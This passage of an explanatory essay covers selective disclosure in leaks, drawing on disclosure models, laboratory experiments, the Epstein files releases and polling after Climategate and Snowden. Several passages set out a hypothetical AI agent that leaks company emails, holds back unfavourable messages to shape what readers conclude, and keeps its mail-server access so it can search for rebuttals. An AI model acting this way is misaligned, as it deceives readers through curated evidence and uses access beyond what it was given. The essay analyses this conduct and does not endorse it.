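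Even a slight suspicion that the archive is larger than it looks should sharply lower a reader's confidence that the system is safe. Suppose the reader is 99% sure that only ten reports exist but allows a 1% chance that there are 1,000. Their confidence should then be about 61%, compared with 98% if they were certain there were only ten. A perfect record is itself a reason to suspect a large archive, because even a safe system would get ten favourable reports out of ten only about six times in a thousand, whereas someone with 1,000 reports can always find ten favourable ones.

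### Imitating a fair sample

Someone who publishes only good news invites that suspicion. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, asks what a sender with a very large dataset should leave out if the reader will study both the size and the make-up of what remains. The sender can drop records but cannot alter or invent them. The reader knows what proportions each possible truth would produce, but not how many records the sender started with. Gao treats the datasets as large enough to ignore chance, so a sender's full dataset always has exactly the proportions the truth would produce.

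One of Gao's examples concerns the quality of a prediction algorithm, such as one that forecasts rain. A good algorithm and a poor one produce different mixes of correct and incorrect forecasts. If the owner of the poor algorithm has 1,000 records, the largest file that could pass for a good algorithm's looks like this:

| Forecast and outcome | Share for a good algorithm | Poor algorithm's records | Records submitted | Records dropped |
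|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry forecast, dry day | 60% | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Rain forecast, rainy day | 20% | 200 | 133 | 67 |
| Rain forecast, dry day | 10% | 300 | 67 | 233 |
| Dry forecast, rainy day | 10% | 100 | 67 | 33 |

The owner keeps all 400 correct dry forecasts and removes some of the other results, including 67 correct forecasts of rain, so that the file resembles a good algorithm's record. The owner leaves in 134 mistakes because a good algorithm would also make some. Gao calls this an imitation strategy, in which the sender submits the evidence that the reader would expect to see if the inflated claim were true.

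If the algorithm can only be good or poor, the owner would do as well submitting just the 400 correct dry forecasts, since the reader learns nothing more from the other records. The proportions matter when there are more possibilities. Gao adds a medium-quality algorithm that seldom misses rain, with only 50 misses in 1,000 records. The owner of the poor algorithm can leave 67 misses in the file to show that it cannot have come from the medium one. The medium algorithm has so few misses that its owner can assemble a convincing file of only 500 records, against 667 for the poor one, so the worse algorithm can end up with the better reputation when the archives are equally large.

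Dropping records makes the file smaller. The owner of a poor algorithm needs 1,000 records to produce a file that the owner of a good one could produce from 667. A larger archive therefore helps the sender, because more records remain after the unfavorable ones are removed. For the medium algorithm, Gao finds that an owner with few records submits all of them, and the reader still has some doubt. An owner with more records submits everything, and the reader believes it. An owner with even more does better by dropping some records and posing as the owner of a good algorithm.

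The reader in this model knows that the sender may have removed records. A file of 500 records with a good algorithm's proportions might be complete, or it might be what remains of a file of 750 after trimming, so the reader discounts it. As a result, the reader also trusts honest senders with small archives less than they deserve.

The sender's advantage depends on readers not knowing how large the archive is. As they become more certain of its size, the advantage shrinks and the outcome approaches full disclosure. Readers who expect a larger archive are also more sceptical of any given file. Facebook therefore had something to gain by reminding people that Haugen's documents came from a collection of millions.

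In the ten-report example, the sender could show only ten reports, and a reader who knew about all 1,000 still learned nothing. In Gao's model, by contrast, the sender can submit everything, so a reader who knows the size of the archive can ask why the file is smaller.

The model fits leaked email less well than test data because nobody knows what proportion of an honest company's messages should sound cynical, so a reader cannot check a release against the expected mix. As in the model, some dull or unhelpful messages in a release are probably only weak evidence that nobody selected it, because a careful selector would leave some in. Gao adds that an observer could not detect the omissions from the published proportions without some idea of how much data the sender should have.

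### Gathering more evidence in secret

In Gao's model, the sender has a fixed archive. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) lets the sender add to it. The sender first commits publicly to a test, and everyone sees the result. The sender can then run more tests in secret and publish only the results they like. The reader does not know how many more tests the sender can run.

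Dai and colleagues' main example is the drug industry, where companies register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug's approval and hide or delay the findings. The law requires companies to report those findings too, but in a count the paper cites, only 40.9% of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

In their worked example, the truth is either good or bad, and the reader chooses an action of 0, 2 or 3, which can be thought of as millions of dollars for a project. The reader gives nothing if the chance that the project is good is below one third, $2 million if it is between one third and two thirds, and $3 million if it is above two thirds. The sender wants the reader to give as much as possible.

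Suppose the public test leaves the reader at 50%, giving the sender an expected payoff of 2. A sender who can run a decisive test in secret seems to risk nothing by doing so. The sender can publish a good result and get 3, or withhold a bad one and apparently still get 2.

But the reader can anticipate this. If the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the sender ran such a test, silence lowers the reader's estimate that the project is good from 50% to about 29%, and the sender gets nothing. Even a sender who never ran a second test gets nothing, because they can't prove that they didn't. Senders who can look for more evidence in secret can therefore end up worse off than if they could commit to stopping after the first test.

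Suspicion does no harm if the sender has nothing to gain after the first result. A reader who already gives 3 cannot give more, and one who is certain that the project is bad will not change their mind. Suspicion also does little harm if the reader knows how many tests the sender can run. If everyone knows that the limit is five, the sender can run five pointless tests and publish them all to prove that nothing is hidden. Suspicion does harm when another test would benefit the sender and many different limits are plausible. Dai and colleagues show that the sender then does worse than with a binding promise in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which each side responds as well as possible to the other.

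An agent that keeps its access to a company's mail server after a first release is in a similar position. When the company replies, the agent can search for a message that contradicts the reply, publish it if there is one, and otherwise stay quiet. A suspicious reader would take the agent's silence as some evidence that the reply is true. A naive reader would not, so an agent with naive readers loses nothing when its search fails.

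### Do people correct for selection?

The number game tests the simplest kind of suspicion. Jin and colleagues had 324 people, mostly undergraduates, play it for 45 rounds at a Harvard laboratory. Senders showed their number more than 90% of the time when it was a 4 or 5 and more than 80% of the time when it was a 3, but only 44.5% of the time when it was a 2 and 11% when it was a 1.

In the sessions without feedback, when senders showed no number, readers guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, depending on whether players kept the same role throughout. They would have guessed 1 if unraveling had been complete, so senders with a 2 gained by hiding it. Readers understood that almost nobody showed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders showed a 2 or 3, so they overestimated the hidden numbers. Playing both roles did not help much, and many people who hid low numbers as senders were too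 trusting as readers.

Telling players the true number after every round did help. The average guess after silence fell to about 1.9, and by the end behaviour had converged on the unraveling prediction. Late in some sessions without this feedback, the experimenters showed players how often senders had reported each number, but this did not have the same effect. The public almost never gets prompt feedback on a leak, and it got none on the climate scientists' emails.

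Leaks more closely resemble selection from a larger pool. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw the letters on a pool of balls drawn from it. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried an A and 10% a D, while in a yellow urn the percentages were reversed. The sender could show one ball or three, and the pool held either exactly that many balls, ten, or 50. The reader then stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher it was.

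When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, readers put the probability of red at 0.82 on average, the correct answer. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they said 0.64. The correct answer is about 0.50 if senders always show their best ball, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time. By that standard, readers lowered their estimate by a little over half as much as they should have.

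But a minority of senders, 17% in the version with three balls shown from 50, tended to hold back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked deceiving people, and they earned less as a result. An A was therefore somewhat better evidence than the theory implies. Readers were still too optimistic given what senders actually did, by about 10 percentage points on average when the sender picked one ball from 50 and about 7 when there was only one ball.

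The reluctant senders also made communication more informative than predicted. When senders showed one ball out of 50, the predicted correlation between the true colour and a reader's best possible guess was only 0.06. Senders' actual choices would have allowed a correlation of 0.38, and readers achieved 0.23. Readers learned something mainly because some senders were more honest than their interests required. An AI system releasing documents might or might not be similarly honest.

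Showing more evidence helped only when the pool was fairly small. Showing three balls instead of one raised the correlation readers achieved from 0.26 to 0.62 when senders had ten balls to pick from, but brought no significant improvement when they had 50. A rule requiring senders to show their full quota would have done little in either case, because senders with a choice of balls almost always showed that many anyway.

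*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports another case of senders misjudging readers. Senders in its laboratory experiment disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They did so because they expected readers to distrust someone who revealed only one of the two, but readers did not become more sceptical.

These experiments probably overstate how well people correct for selection in a leak. Farina and colleagues told readers how many balls the sender had and showed them the full set after each round. Newspaper readers don't know how large the archive is or what else it contains. But they may distrust a source for reasons absent from the experiments, such as its politics. That might make them reject the documents altogether, which is a different mistake from failing to allow for selection.

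### When a rival has documents too

Letting a critic publish as well can cancel the bias in a developer's selection without helping readers learn whether the system is safe. Suppose the critic has access to the same 1,000 reports and releases ten unfavourable ones. A naive reader now sees ten of each and goes back to 50% confidence that the system is safe. This is better than a false 98%, but the reader would end up at 50% whether or not the system was safe. The full archive would settle the question almost completely, because it would contain about 600 favourable reports if the system was safe and about 400 if it was not.

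Having a rival also doesn't necessarily make either side more forthcoming. Kartik and colleagues study senders who each may or may not hold a piece of evidence, facing a reader who interprets silence correctly. If neither publishing nor withholding carries an expense or penalty of its own, each sender discloses exactly what they would have disclosed alone. The reader still gains from hearing a second source.

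This can change when publishing is expensive, as it can be when lawyers have to sort and redact documents. Suppose a sender's evidence is only just worth the expense. If the sender stays silent, the reader will think worse of the sender's case than the sender does. But the sender expects a rival's evidence to move the reader, on average, towards what the sender privately believes, which would partly correct the reader's mistake for free. The sender therefore saves the money and stays silent. Both senders may reason this way, so the reader can end up worse informed than with one sender, even if the two want opposite things.

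A rival has the opposite effect if withholding costs money. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. In such cases, a sender who is only just willing to hide something benefits when the reader thinks too well of the sender. A rival's evidence could remove that benefit, so both sides disclose more. In the invented case, the company would have to pay lawyers to clear the engineers' messages for release, but it probably faces no legal penalty for withholding them.

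Giving both sides equal space can still mislead readers who take evidence at face value. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) imagine two organisations with opposite aims that own studies of the same question, and a reader who averages the published results. One fifth of the studies give a value of 9 and the rest give 4, so the true average is 5. One organisation releases only its 9s and the other only its 4s. If an editor prints equal numbers from each side, the reader gets an average of 6.5.

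Cao and Sun instead propose giving every study its own space before anyone knows the results, and leaving that space blank if the owner withholds the study. The organisation that wants a high figure then fills a fifth of its spaces, and its opponent fills four fifths. The visible results average 5, even though each side shows only the studies that suit it. If both sides could give their blank spaces to the studies they show, the rarity of the 9s would no longer limit their influence, and the average would return to 6.5.

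The arrangement works in large pools when both sides' evidence comes from the same population. It also needs a list of studies drawn up in advance, such as a registry of drug trials. No such list exists for a company's email. A newspaper that gives the leaker and the target half a page each follows the rule that produced 6.5.

A target can also challenge a leak without publishing anything, by saying that the leaker left out important material. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model something similar in court, where one party questions the other to persuade the judge that it withheld relevant information. They find that, without appropriate safeguards, this questioning makes rulings worse. A company whose emails have leaked can always say that they are unrepresentative, whether or not it has others that would change a reader's mind.

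## How do volume and timing hide intent?

In the experiments above, readers could take in everything the sender showed them. A mass leak is too large for anyone to take in, so a releaser can publish a document in one and still keep most people from seeing it.

### Three effects of volume

Suppose the agent in the invented case had sent reporters nearly all of the company's 200,000 messages, holding back only the 500 or so in which engineers defend the licensing law.

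A release of this size makes particular documents hard to find. If a manager once wrote that the law would prevent accidents, that message is now public, but a reporter would have to know it exists to look for it.

Volume also makes a selective release look complete. Hardly anyone would suspect that 0.25% of the messages were missing. A reporter who wondered what the engineers thought of the law would find thousands of their emails, all on other subjects, and might conclude that they had no opinion on it. If only 400 messages had been released, the reporter would at least have known that there were more.

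Finally, when a release is too large to read in full, whoever searches it first chooses what matters. Reporters start from a keyword, a tip or a rival's story. If the agent had attached a list of twenty messages to read first, those twenty would probably have become the news.

A large release can bury something damaging that the releaser had to publish, or make the record look complete when the releaser has held something damaging back. Whoever searches the material first can benefit, including the target.

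### Fifty years of reading

Reading three million pages at two minutes a page takes 100,000 hours, or 50 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

A reader might try a random sample instead. If 30 of the three million pages matter, the results look like this:

| Pages sampled | Working time | Chance of finding at least one that matters | Number found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 months | 10% | 0.1 |
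| 50,000 | 10 months | 40% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 20 months | 64% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 5 years | 96% | 3 |

Sampling works well for estimating proportions, such as the share of pages that are press cuttings. It is nearly useless for finding a few rare pages, and after five years the reader would still have missed about 27 of the 30.

A crowd can get through the pages faster. If 5,000 volunteers divided them up, each would need 20 hours. But somebody would have to assign the pages, and each volunteer would have to recognise an important page without having seen the others that explain it.

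### Flooding a reader on purpose, or by accident

*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) models a person who can learn more before deciding whether to do something, such as buy an insurance plan. How much she learns depends on how hard an expert works to explain the plan and how much attention she gives it. Her attention is limited, so giving more to one topic leaves less for others. The expert earns money only if the person buys.

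The expert's behaviour depends on whether the customer is already inclined to buy. Say the plan will either save her $100 or cost her $100. If she thinks it will probably cost her money, she will refuse unless she learns something good, so the expert explains it as clearly as he can. If she thinks it will probably save her money, she will buy unless she learns something bad, so the expert would prefer her to learn nothing more about it. Persson calls such a subject inconvenient.

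The expert would not choose to mention an inconvenient topic. If a law requires him to, and he can easily raise other topics, he adds many irrelevant ones. The buyer has time to study only two topics, and finding out which are relevant takes effort. If she picks two at random, she is sure to include the one that matters when there is only one other, but her chance falls to 10% with 19 others and 0.2% with 999. She could check the topics one by one, but with 999 distractions she would go through about 500 on average before reaching the right one. With enough distractions, the search is not worth the effort, and she buys the plan as she would have anyway. Persson concludes that disclosure laws may have to specify how people present information as well as what they reveal.

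Persson also shows how overload can arise without anyone intending it. In this version, many experts compete for attention, each promoting their own proposal. When the decision-maker is hard to contact, only experts with good proposals bother, so she can trust that a message is worth reading. As contact gets easier, weak proposals arrive too and she has to sort them. Eventually there are so many that she stops sorting and picks at random, so she chooses worse despite having more proposals to choose from.

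To the reader, an accidental flood of documents looks much like a deliberate one, so its size is weak evidence of whether somebody meant to overwhelm her. The model also has only one reader, whereas thousands of people may search a leak and share what they find.

### Truthful reports that are hard to read

Jin, Luca and Martin, who ran the number game on silence, also tested what happens when senders have to tell the truth but can make it tedious to work out. In *Complex Disclosure* (2018), they had 294 people play 30 rounds each at a Harvard laboratory. The computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to the sender, who chose a report length from 1 to 20. The reader then saw a list of that many whole numbers, some negative, which always added up to the secret number. Readers had 60 seconds to guess the secret number and earned more for accuracy, while senders earned more when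 readers guessed high.

If readers were suspicious enough of long reports, unraveling should happen here too, and every sender except one with a 1 would have a reason to send a simple report. But senders used five numbers or fewer less than half the time. More than 72% of senders whose secret number was 1 or 2 sent reports of 15 numbers or more, while more than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 used five or fewer.

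Senders with low numbers gained from this. Readers guessed about 1.2 too high when the secret number was 1, and 0.9 too high when it was 2. Part of the error is mechanical, since nobody can guess below 1 and any mistake about a secret 1 raises the average guess. But when the secret number was the highest possible, and mistakes could only lower the average, readers were off by just 0.4. The median guess was correct for every secret number, so the typical reader did the sum correctly and senders gained from those who didn't.

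Players learned the true number after every round. In the game about silence, this feedback made behaviour match the unraveling prediction. In this game, readers improved, but long reports stayed common and profitable to the end.

After the last round, the players estimated that the hidden number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers had averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, and during play readers had guessed 4.2 on average. They were too suspicious of long reports in general, yet they trusted individual ones too much. Jin and colleagues think overconfidence explains part of this. A reader who hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7 should doubt the sum, because senders with a 7 seldom write such long reports. About a third of the players who took a maths test afterwards overestimated their scores.

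Adding 20 numbers in a minute is very different from searching a mass leak. All the information needed to answer was always on the screen, so the experiment is evidence about burying information but not about missing documents.

Outside the laboratory, hard-to-read reports can accompany good news as well as bad. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, compared the readability of companies' financial reports with how share prices moved when the companies announced results, using data from 1994 to 2019. Companies with very good or very bad news wrote more complex reports than those in between, so complexity alone doesn't prove concealment. They suggest that good news sometimes needs technical detail to convince experts, while bad news gives managers a reason to confuse non-experts. The differences were small, about 1% on one common readability score.

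### The Epstein files

Jeffrey Epstein was an American financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. In 2025 and 2026, Democrats, Republicans and the Justice Department published very different quantities of documents about him.

The Republican-led House Oversight Committee began by releasing 33,295 pages from the Justice Department in September 2025, according to its *Oversight Committee Releases Epstein Records Provided by the Department of Justice* (2025). Democrats on the committee replied that 97% of the pages were already public, according to CBS News' *Jeffrey Epstein files released by House panel include court documents*. If they were right, about 1,000 pages were new.

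On November 12, the House Oversight Democrats published three emails chosen from 23,000 documents that Epstein's estate had given the committee (*House Oversight Committee Releases Jeffrey Epstein Email Correspondence*, 2025). In the emails, Epstein wrote that Donald Trump had "spent hours at my house" with a victim and "knew about the girls". Nobody has corroborated these claims, and the White House denies them.

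Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, and four staff members had picked the three emails in six days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robert Garcia leads Democrats’ strategy on Epstein probe, to GOP’s dismay* (2025). Even if every document were one page long, five people reading at two minutes a page would each have needed more than 25 hours a day. They must have skimmed or searched, so what they found depended on what they were looking for. According to the newspaper, they were looking for material on Trump's relationship with Epstein, although Garcia says he wants to expose wrongdoing by anyone, whatever their party.

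A few hours later, the committee's Republicans published about 20,000 pages from the estate, with a press release of only a few lines, *Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) noted that the new files included book pages and news articles.

The White House accused the Democrats of leaking selectively to smear Trump, pointing out that they had blacked out the name of Virginia Giuffre, a victim who had said before her death that she had not seen Trump take part in abuse. A Republican spokesperson told NOTUS that Democrats were also withholding records that named Democratic officials, and that the committee would publish everything once it had removed details identifying victims. The committee did so the same day. Garcia told the Los Angeles Times that the Republicans would probably have released nothing without the three emails.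 He said the Democrats had planned to publish the whole set in stages over the following week to protect victims' privacy.

Both sides' conduct can be explained innocently. Democrats who found three alarming emails had a reason to publish them quickly. If the Republicans thought that selection was unfair, publishing the archive was the right response, and it let anyone read the three emails alongside the rest. If the Republicans hoped to bury the three emails, they failed, because the Democrats had searched the archive first and reporters already knew which emails to read. Within days Trump dropped his opposition to a bill requiring the Justice Department to release its own files, and on November 19 he signed it.

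### Three million pages from the Justice Department

The department published its first records under the new law on December 19. At least 550 pages were entirely black, including three consecutive documents totalling 255 pages, according to CBS News' *Over 500 pages in initial Epstein files release were entirely blacked out*. On January 30, 2026, the department added more than three million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million pages by its own count.

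According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Publishes 3.5 Million Responsive Pages* (2026), officials withheld material that was duplicate, legally privileged or unrelated to the cases, or that showed violence. They said they had told reviewers to black out only what would protect victims and their families, and had not hidden any politician or other notable person. They also warned that the files might contain fakes because they included everything the public had sent to the FBI, and said that some of these submissions made false claims about Trump. A search for a famous name will therefore turn up anonymous tips alongside the investigators' own evidence.

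Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said the Justice Department had reviewed six million pages, so about half remained unpublished. Duplicates could account for many of those pages, because the department defined the term broadly. Rye (2026), in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, quotes instructions that let reviewers mark an email as a duplicate if a later message in the same chain contained its text. Reviewers could also mark anything the department had already officially released as a duplicate. A chain of ten replies could yield nine duplicates under the first rule. Rye, a blogger who is highly critical of the department, also points out that reviewers who judged a document irrelevant could move on without adding any other label.

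The stated reasons were not entirely consistent. The January announcement said all withheld material fell into its listed categories, which did not include active investigations. But a department spokesperson later cited an ongoing federal investigation as a reason, according to a CNN analysis carried by KRDO. Outsiders cannot tell how many pages each reason accounts for.

The redactions removed too little in some places and too much in others. Fortune (2026) reported that the files exposed names, email addresses and nude photographs, and that lawyers said this had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) found images in which reviewers had covered men's faces and left women's visible. In one image, a black box hid Trump's face in a news article. ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026)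 reported that Republican and Democratic lawmakers who read uncensored files at the Justice Department said it had wrongly blacked out some passages.

Haste could explain much of this. At two minutes a page, six million pages would have kept the department's 500 or so reviewers busy for ten weeks, almost exactly the time between the signing of the law and the January release. Covering a face in a published news article conceals nothing, so it looks more like a mistake than a plan. Redacted passages that protect powerful men would be better evidence of intent, but a few examples from millions of pages do not show a pattern, and somebody would need to count the errors and check whom they favoured.

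The collection has also kept changing. CBS News' *The DOJ has been taking down Epstein files. Here's what remains* counted about 2.7 million pages still online, over 65,000 fewer than at first. One removed file showed the faces of 21 survivors, an obvious reason to take it down, but CBS found no clear reason for removing others, such as a call log in which every name was already blacked out. CBS News' *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why* reported that in June a judge ordered the department to unredact several files or explain why it could not. In October, CBS News' *Classified material missing from Epstein files, documents suggest* described missing pages and a reference to classified documents, although Blanche had long maintained that the files held no national-security secrets.

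On November 10, 2026, the Republican-led committee criticised the administration for mishandling the release, according to Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). The department replied that it had already dealt with the committee's recommendations, and Garcia called the investigation incomplete, according to The Dispute Index's *House Oversight Epstein report* (2026).

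The size of the January release is almost no evidence of intent. Congress had ordered the department to publish nearly everything, so it would have published millions of pages whether it was honest or not. The unexplained removals and the shifting reasons are stronger evidence, because an honest department could easily have avoided them, although an honest but disorganised one might not have.

### One dump or many instalments

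Someone who publishes everything at once gives up control of the material. Coverage may peak within days, and after that anyone, including the target, can look for context. Publishing in instalments, as WikiLeaks did with the Podesta emails in 2016, lets the releaser choose which document comes next. Each batch can get its own day of news coverage, and the target has to respond without knowing what is coming.

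House Democrats released photographs from Epstein's estate in instalments, drawing on a collection of about 95,000. *Democrats release more Epstein photos with a promise of more to come*, from Rep. Min's office, reports that they published one batch the day before the Justice Department's December deadline. Garcia said they had gone through about three quarters of the pictures and were working with lawyers and survivors' groups to make sure no victim could be identified. Protecting victims is a good reason to publish slowly, but it does not explain the choice of day. Even so, if they released photographs as soon as they were ready, some batches would fall before a deadline by chance.

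Instalments have one advantage for readers. People who expect another batch next week know they have not seen everything, whereas after a single huge dump they are more likely to think they have.

### Busy news days

Releasers who want attention should avoid days with other big news, while those who have to disclose something embarrassing should choose them. On September 11, 2001, after the attacks on New York, Jo Moore, a British government press officer, wrote in an email that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Persson cites the case, which is unusual because the motive is in writing, as an example of manipulating attention.

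Without such an email, researchers have to look for patterns across many events. Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya did this in a 2018 paper on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, using data from 2000 to 2011. They found that Israeli attacks were more likely the day before other important events dominated American news, provided those events were predictable, such as elections or major sports finals. The pattern held for attacks that risked civilian casualties and that Israel could postpone with little downside. They found no such timing in Palestinian attacks.

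The predictable events matter to the argument because an attack might coincide with a crowded news day for some unrelated reason, but a planner can only exploit crowding that they see coming. Milena Djourelova and Durante later found a similar pattern in four decades of US presidents' executive orders. Presidents signed more orders just before days when predictable news was likely to crowd out coverage of them, but only when the opposing party controlled at least part of Congress and was likely to object.

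Crowding out has real effects. Persson cites work by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, who found that the United States gave less relief aid for natural disasters that coincided with major sports events.

These studies show that governments time some controversial acts, but they cannot show whether any particular release was timed. The White House said the Democrats had published the three Epstein emails to distract from a House vote that day to end a government shutdown. But that same day, supporters of the bill on the Justice Department's files were about to force a vote on it, which would give the Democrats a different motive. The estate had also handed over the documents only about a week earlier.

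The Justice Department published both of its large releases on Fridays, a day with a reputation for being used to bury news. The law set the December date, so that date isn't evidence of the department's intent. The department chose the January date, but because one weekday in five is a Friday, a Friday release is at most five times as likely from a department trying to bury the files as from one that picked a weekday at random.

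### When an AI system does the reading

An AI system can go through three million pages in hours or days, so volume protects a buried document much less than it used to. How much less depends on the system's error rates. Suppose it flags 95% of the 30 pages that matter and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reporters then have about 30,000 flagged pages to check, fewer than one in a thousand of which matter. At two minutes a page, this takes 1,000 hours, far less than the 100,000 needed to read every page but still too long if the vote is in six days. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, checking takes 100 hours, which a small team could finish in time.

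Reading faster does not reveal documents that are missing from a release. It may even make the release look more complete, because "we searched all three million pages and found nothing" sounds much more convincing than "we read a few thousand". In the altered version of the invented case, an AI system would search all 199,500 messages and correctly report that no engineer had defended the law in them.

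It also changes who chooses what matters, which now depends on the question someone types, how the system ranks its results and what it overlooks. If ten reporters each read a separate random sample of 10,000 pages, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of them found an important page, but if they all put the same question to the same system, they may all get the same answer. If they were reading about a law to restrict AI systems, they would also be trusting such a system to pick out the important arguments for it.

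People who search large releases already depend on processing that they have not checked. Epstein Exposed, an anonymous website about the Epstein files, carried an estimate that 86.2% of the Justice Department's numbered documents were missing. It later called the figure misleading. The department had numbered pages rather than documents, so a 20-page file looked like one document and 19 missing ones. A recount found only 36 missing page numbers within the department's sets of files, though it could not detect pages that were never numbered.

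An AI system's work is also hard to check when important pages are rare. If the system overlooked 15 of the 30 important pages, a person who read a random 10,000 of the pages it had rejected would have about a 5% chance of finding any of them. Investigators with 70,000 messages from AI agents to read face the same problem if only a handful matter. A newsroom could learn more by adding a hundred test pages of the kind it is looking for and counting how many the system flags, although this only tests for things the newsroom has already thought of.

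## How far do leaks change opinion and policy?

Researchers who study real leaks seldom see an effect as clear as the one in the invented case, where support for the licensing law drops after newspapers publish the company's emails. A leak can change what the public believes, what reporters and legislators spend their time on, or what the law says, and any of these can change without the others.

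### The climate scientists' emails

Between autumn 2008 and the start of 2010, the share of Americans who said global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell by nine points, to 74%. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) reports these figures from two surveys, the first of 2,164 people and the second of 1,001. The second survey began a few weeks after someone posted the University of East Anglia emails online.

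The emails cannot explain the whole fall, because other pollsters had recorded declines months before the emails came out. Unemployment had risen from 6.6% to about 10%, and American newspapers had been printing far fewer climate stories than in 2007. The second survey also followed an unusually cold December.

Leiserowitz and colleagues therefore asked people directly about the emails. Only 29% of adults had heard of them, and about a quarter had followed the story at least a little. Among those who had followed it, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists and 47% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, each roughly one in eight of all adults.

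People are poor judges of what changed their minds, though, and fewer than 300 answered these questions. Among those who followed the story, 80% of conservatives but 9% of liberals said they had lost trust in climate scientists. Someone who had doubted those scientists for years could truthfully report trusting them even less without changing any view that would affect a vote.

By contrast, *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that 72% of Americans trusted scientists' statements about the environment at least moderately in 2006, and 74% did in 2020. In June 2010, about a third of Americans remembered hearing about the emails, and most of those remembered no details. Only 9% of Americans said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

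Two measurements 14 years apart could easily miss a temporary drop between them. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite two identically worded polls, taken two weeks apart in late 2009, between which trust fell by 11%. Different organisations ran the polls, so some of that drop may come from their methods. By May 2011, belief in global warming had recovered to 64%. Both sets of results would make sense if the emails caused a modest loss of trust, mostly among people already inclined to doubt the science, and much of that loss later faded.

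Public attention to the Climategate emails faded. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found that searches for "climategate" halved every six days, as Kelly (2014) reports in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science*. Searches for "global warming hoax" were more common in the year before the leak than in the year after it. But Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* points out that search data cannot show what people believed, since someone looking up an alleged hoax may want the rebuttal. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) describes a study in which sceptical blogs gave the emails more attention as public interest declined.

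The effect on the agenda is easier to see. A US senator called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists, and the head of the research unit stepped aside until an inquiry cleared him. The Copenhagen summit ended without a binding treaty, but governments had many other reasons to disagree, and nobody has shown that the emails prevented one.

### Surveillance after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Some described a programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls. The Pew Research Center asked people about the government's collection of phone and internet data. In a separate question, it asked whether they were more worried that anti-terrorism policies restricted civil liberties or failed to protect the country.

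| Survey | Policies restrict liberties too much | Policies protect too little | Approve of data collection | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 32% | 47% | – | – |
| June 2013 | – | – | 48% | 47% |
| July 2013 | 47% | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| January 2014 | – | – | 40% | 53% |
| January 2015 | 37% | 49% | – | – |
| December 2015 | 28% | 56% | – | – |

The leak may not fully explain the 15-point rise in concern for civil liberties, because nearly three years separate the two surveys. Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013), based on 1,480 telephone interviews, shows a 35-point rise among Republican voters who agreed with the Tea Party, a movement hostile to President Obama's government, and no rise among moderate and conservative Democrats.

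Answers to another question also followed party loyalty. In both 2006 and 2013, 47% of Americans said the press should report on secret anti-terrorism methods. But as the presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat between those years, Republican support rose from 26% to 43% and Democratic support fell from 59% to 45%.

Approval of the data collection hardly changed in the first weeks. It fell ten points over the next six months, too much to be chance in samples of about 1,500. By then newspapers had published many more of Snowden's documents, and a federal judge had found the phone programme probably unconstitutional. The decline may therefore owe more to months of new stories than to the first one. Obama's speech on reforming the programme made no measurable difference, according to Pew Research Center's *Obama’s NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014). Half the public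 had heard nothing about his proposals.

Concern for civil liberties then fell. Pew Research Center's *Public’s Terrorism Worries Hold Steady After Paris Attacks* (2015) links the drop to fear of the Islamic State group and dates it to September 2014 or earlier. By December 2015, people who wanted more protection outnumbered those worried about their liberties by two to one, according to figures in Benton Institute's *Americans feel the tensions between privacy and security concerns*.

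Americans also judged the leak and the leaker separately. In January 2014 they were almost evenly divided on whether Snowden had served the public interest, but 56% wanted the government to prosecute him. ABC News' *Attitudes Shift Against Snowden; Fewer than Half Say NSA is Unjustified* (2013) found that 71% of those who thought he had damaged national security wanted him charged, compared with 33% of those who saw no damage.

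### From one document to a law

On June 2, 2015, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records by passing the USA FREEDOM Act. Asking whether Congress would have done so without Snowden's leak is a fair test of how much a leak can change policy, because the public had already known about the programme for years. The collection came to light in 2006, according to EFF, a digital-rights organisation that supported a lawsuit against the programme.

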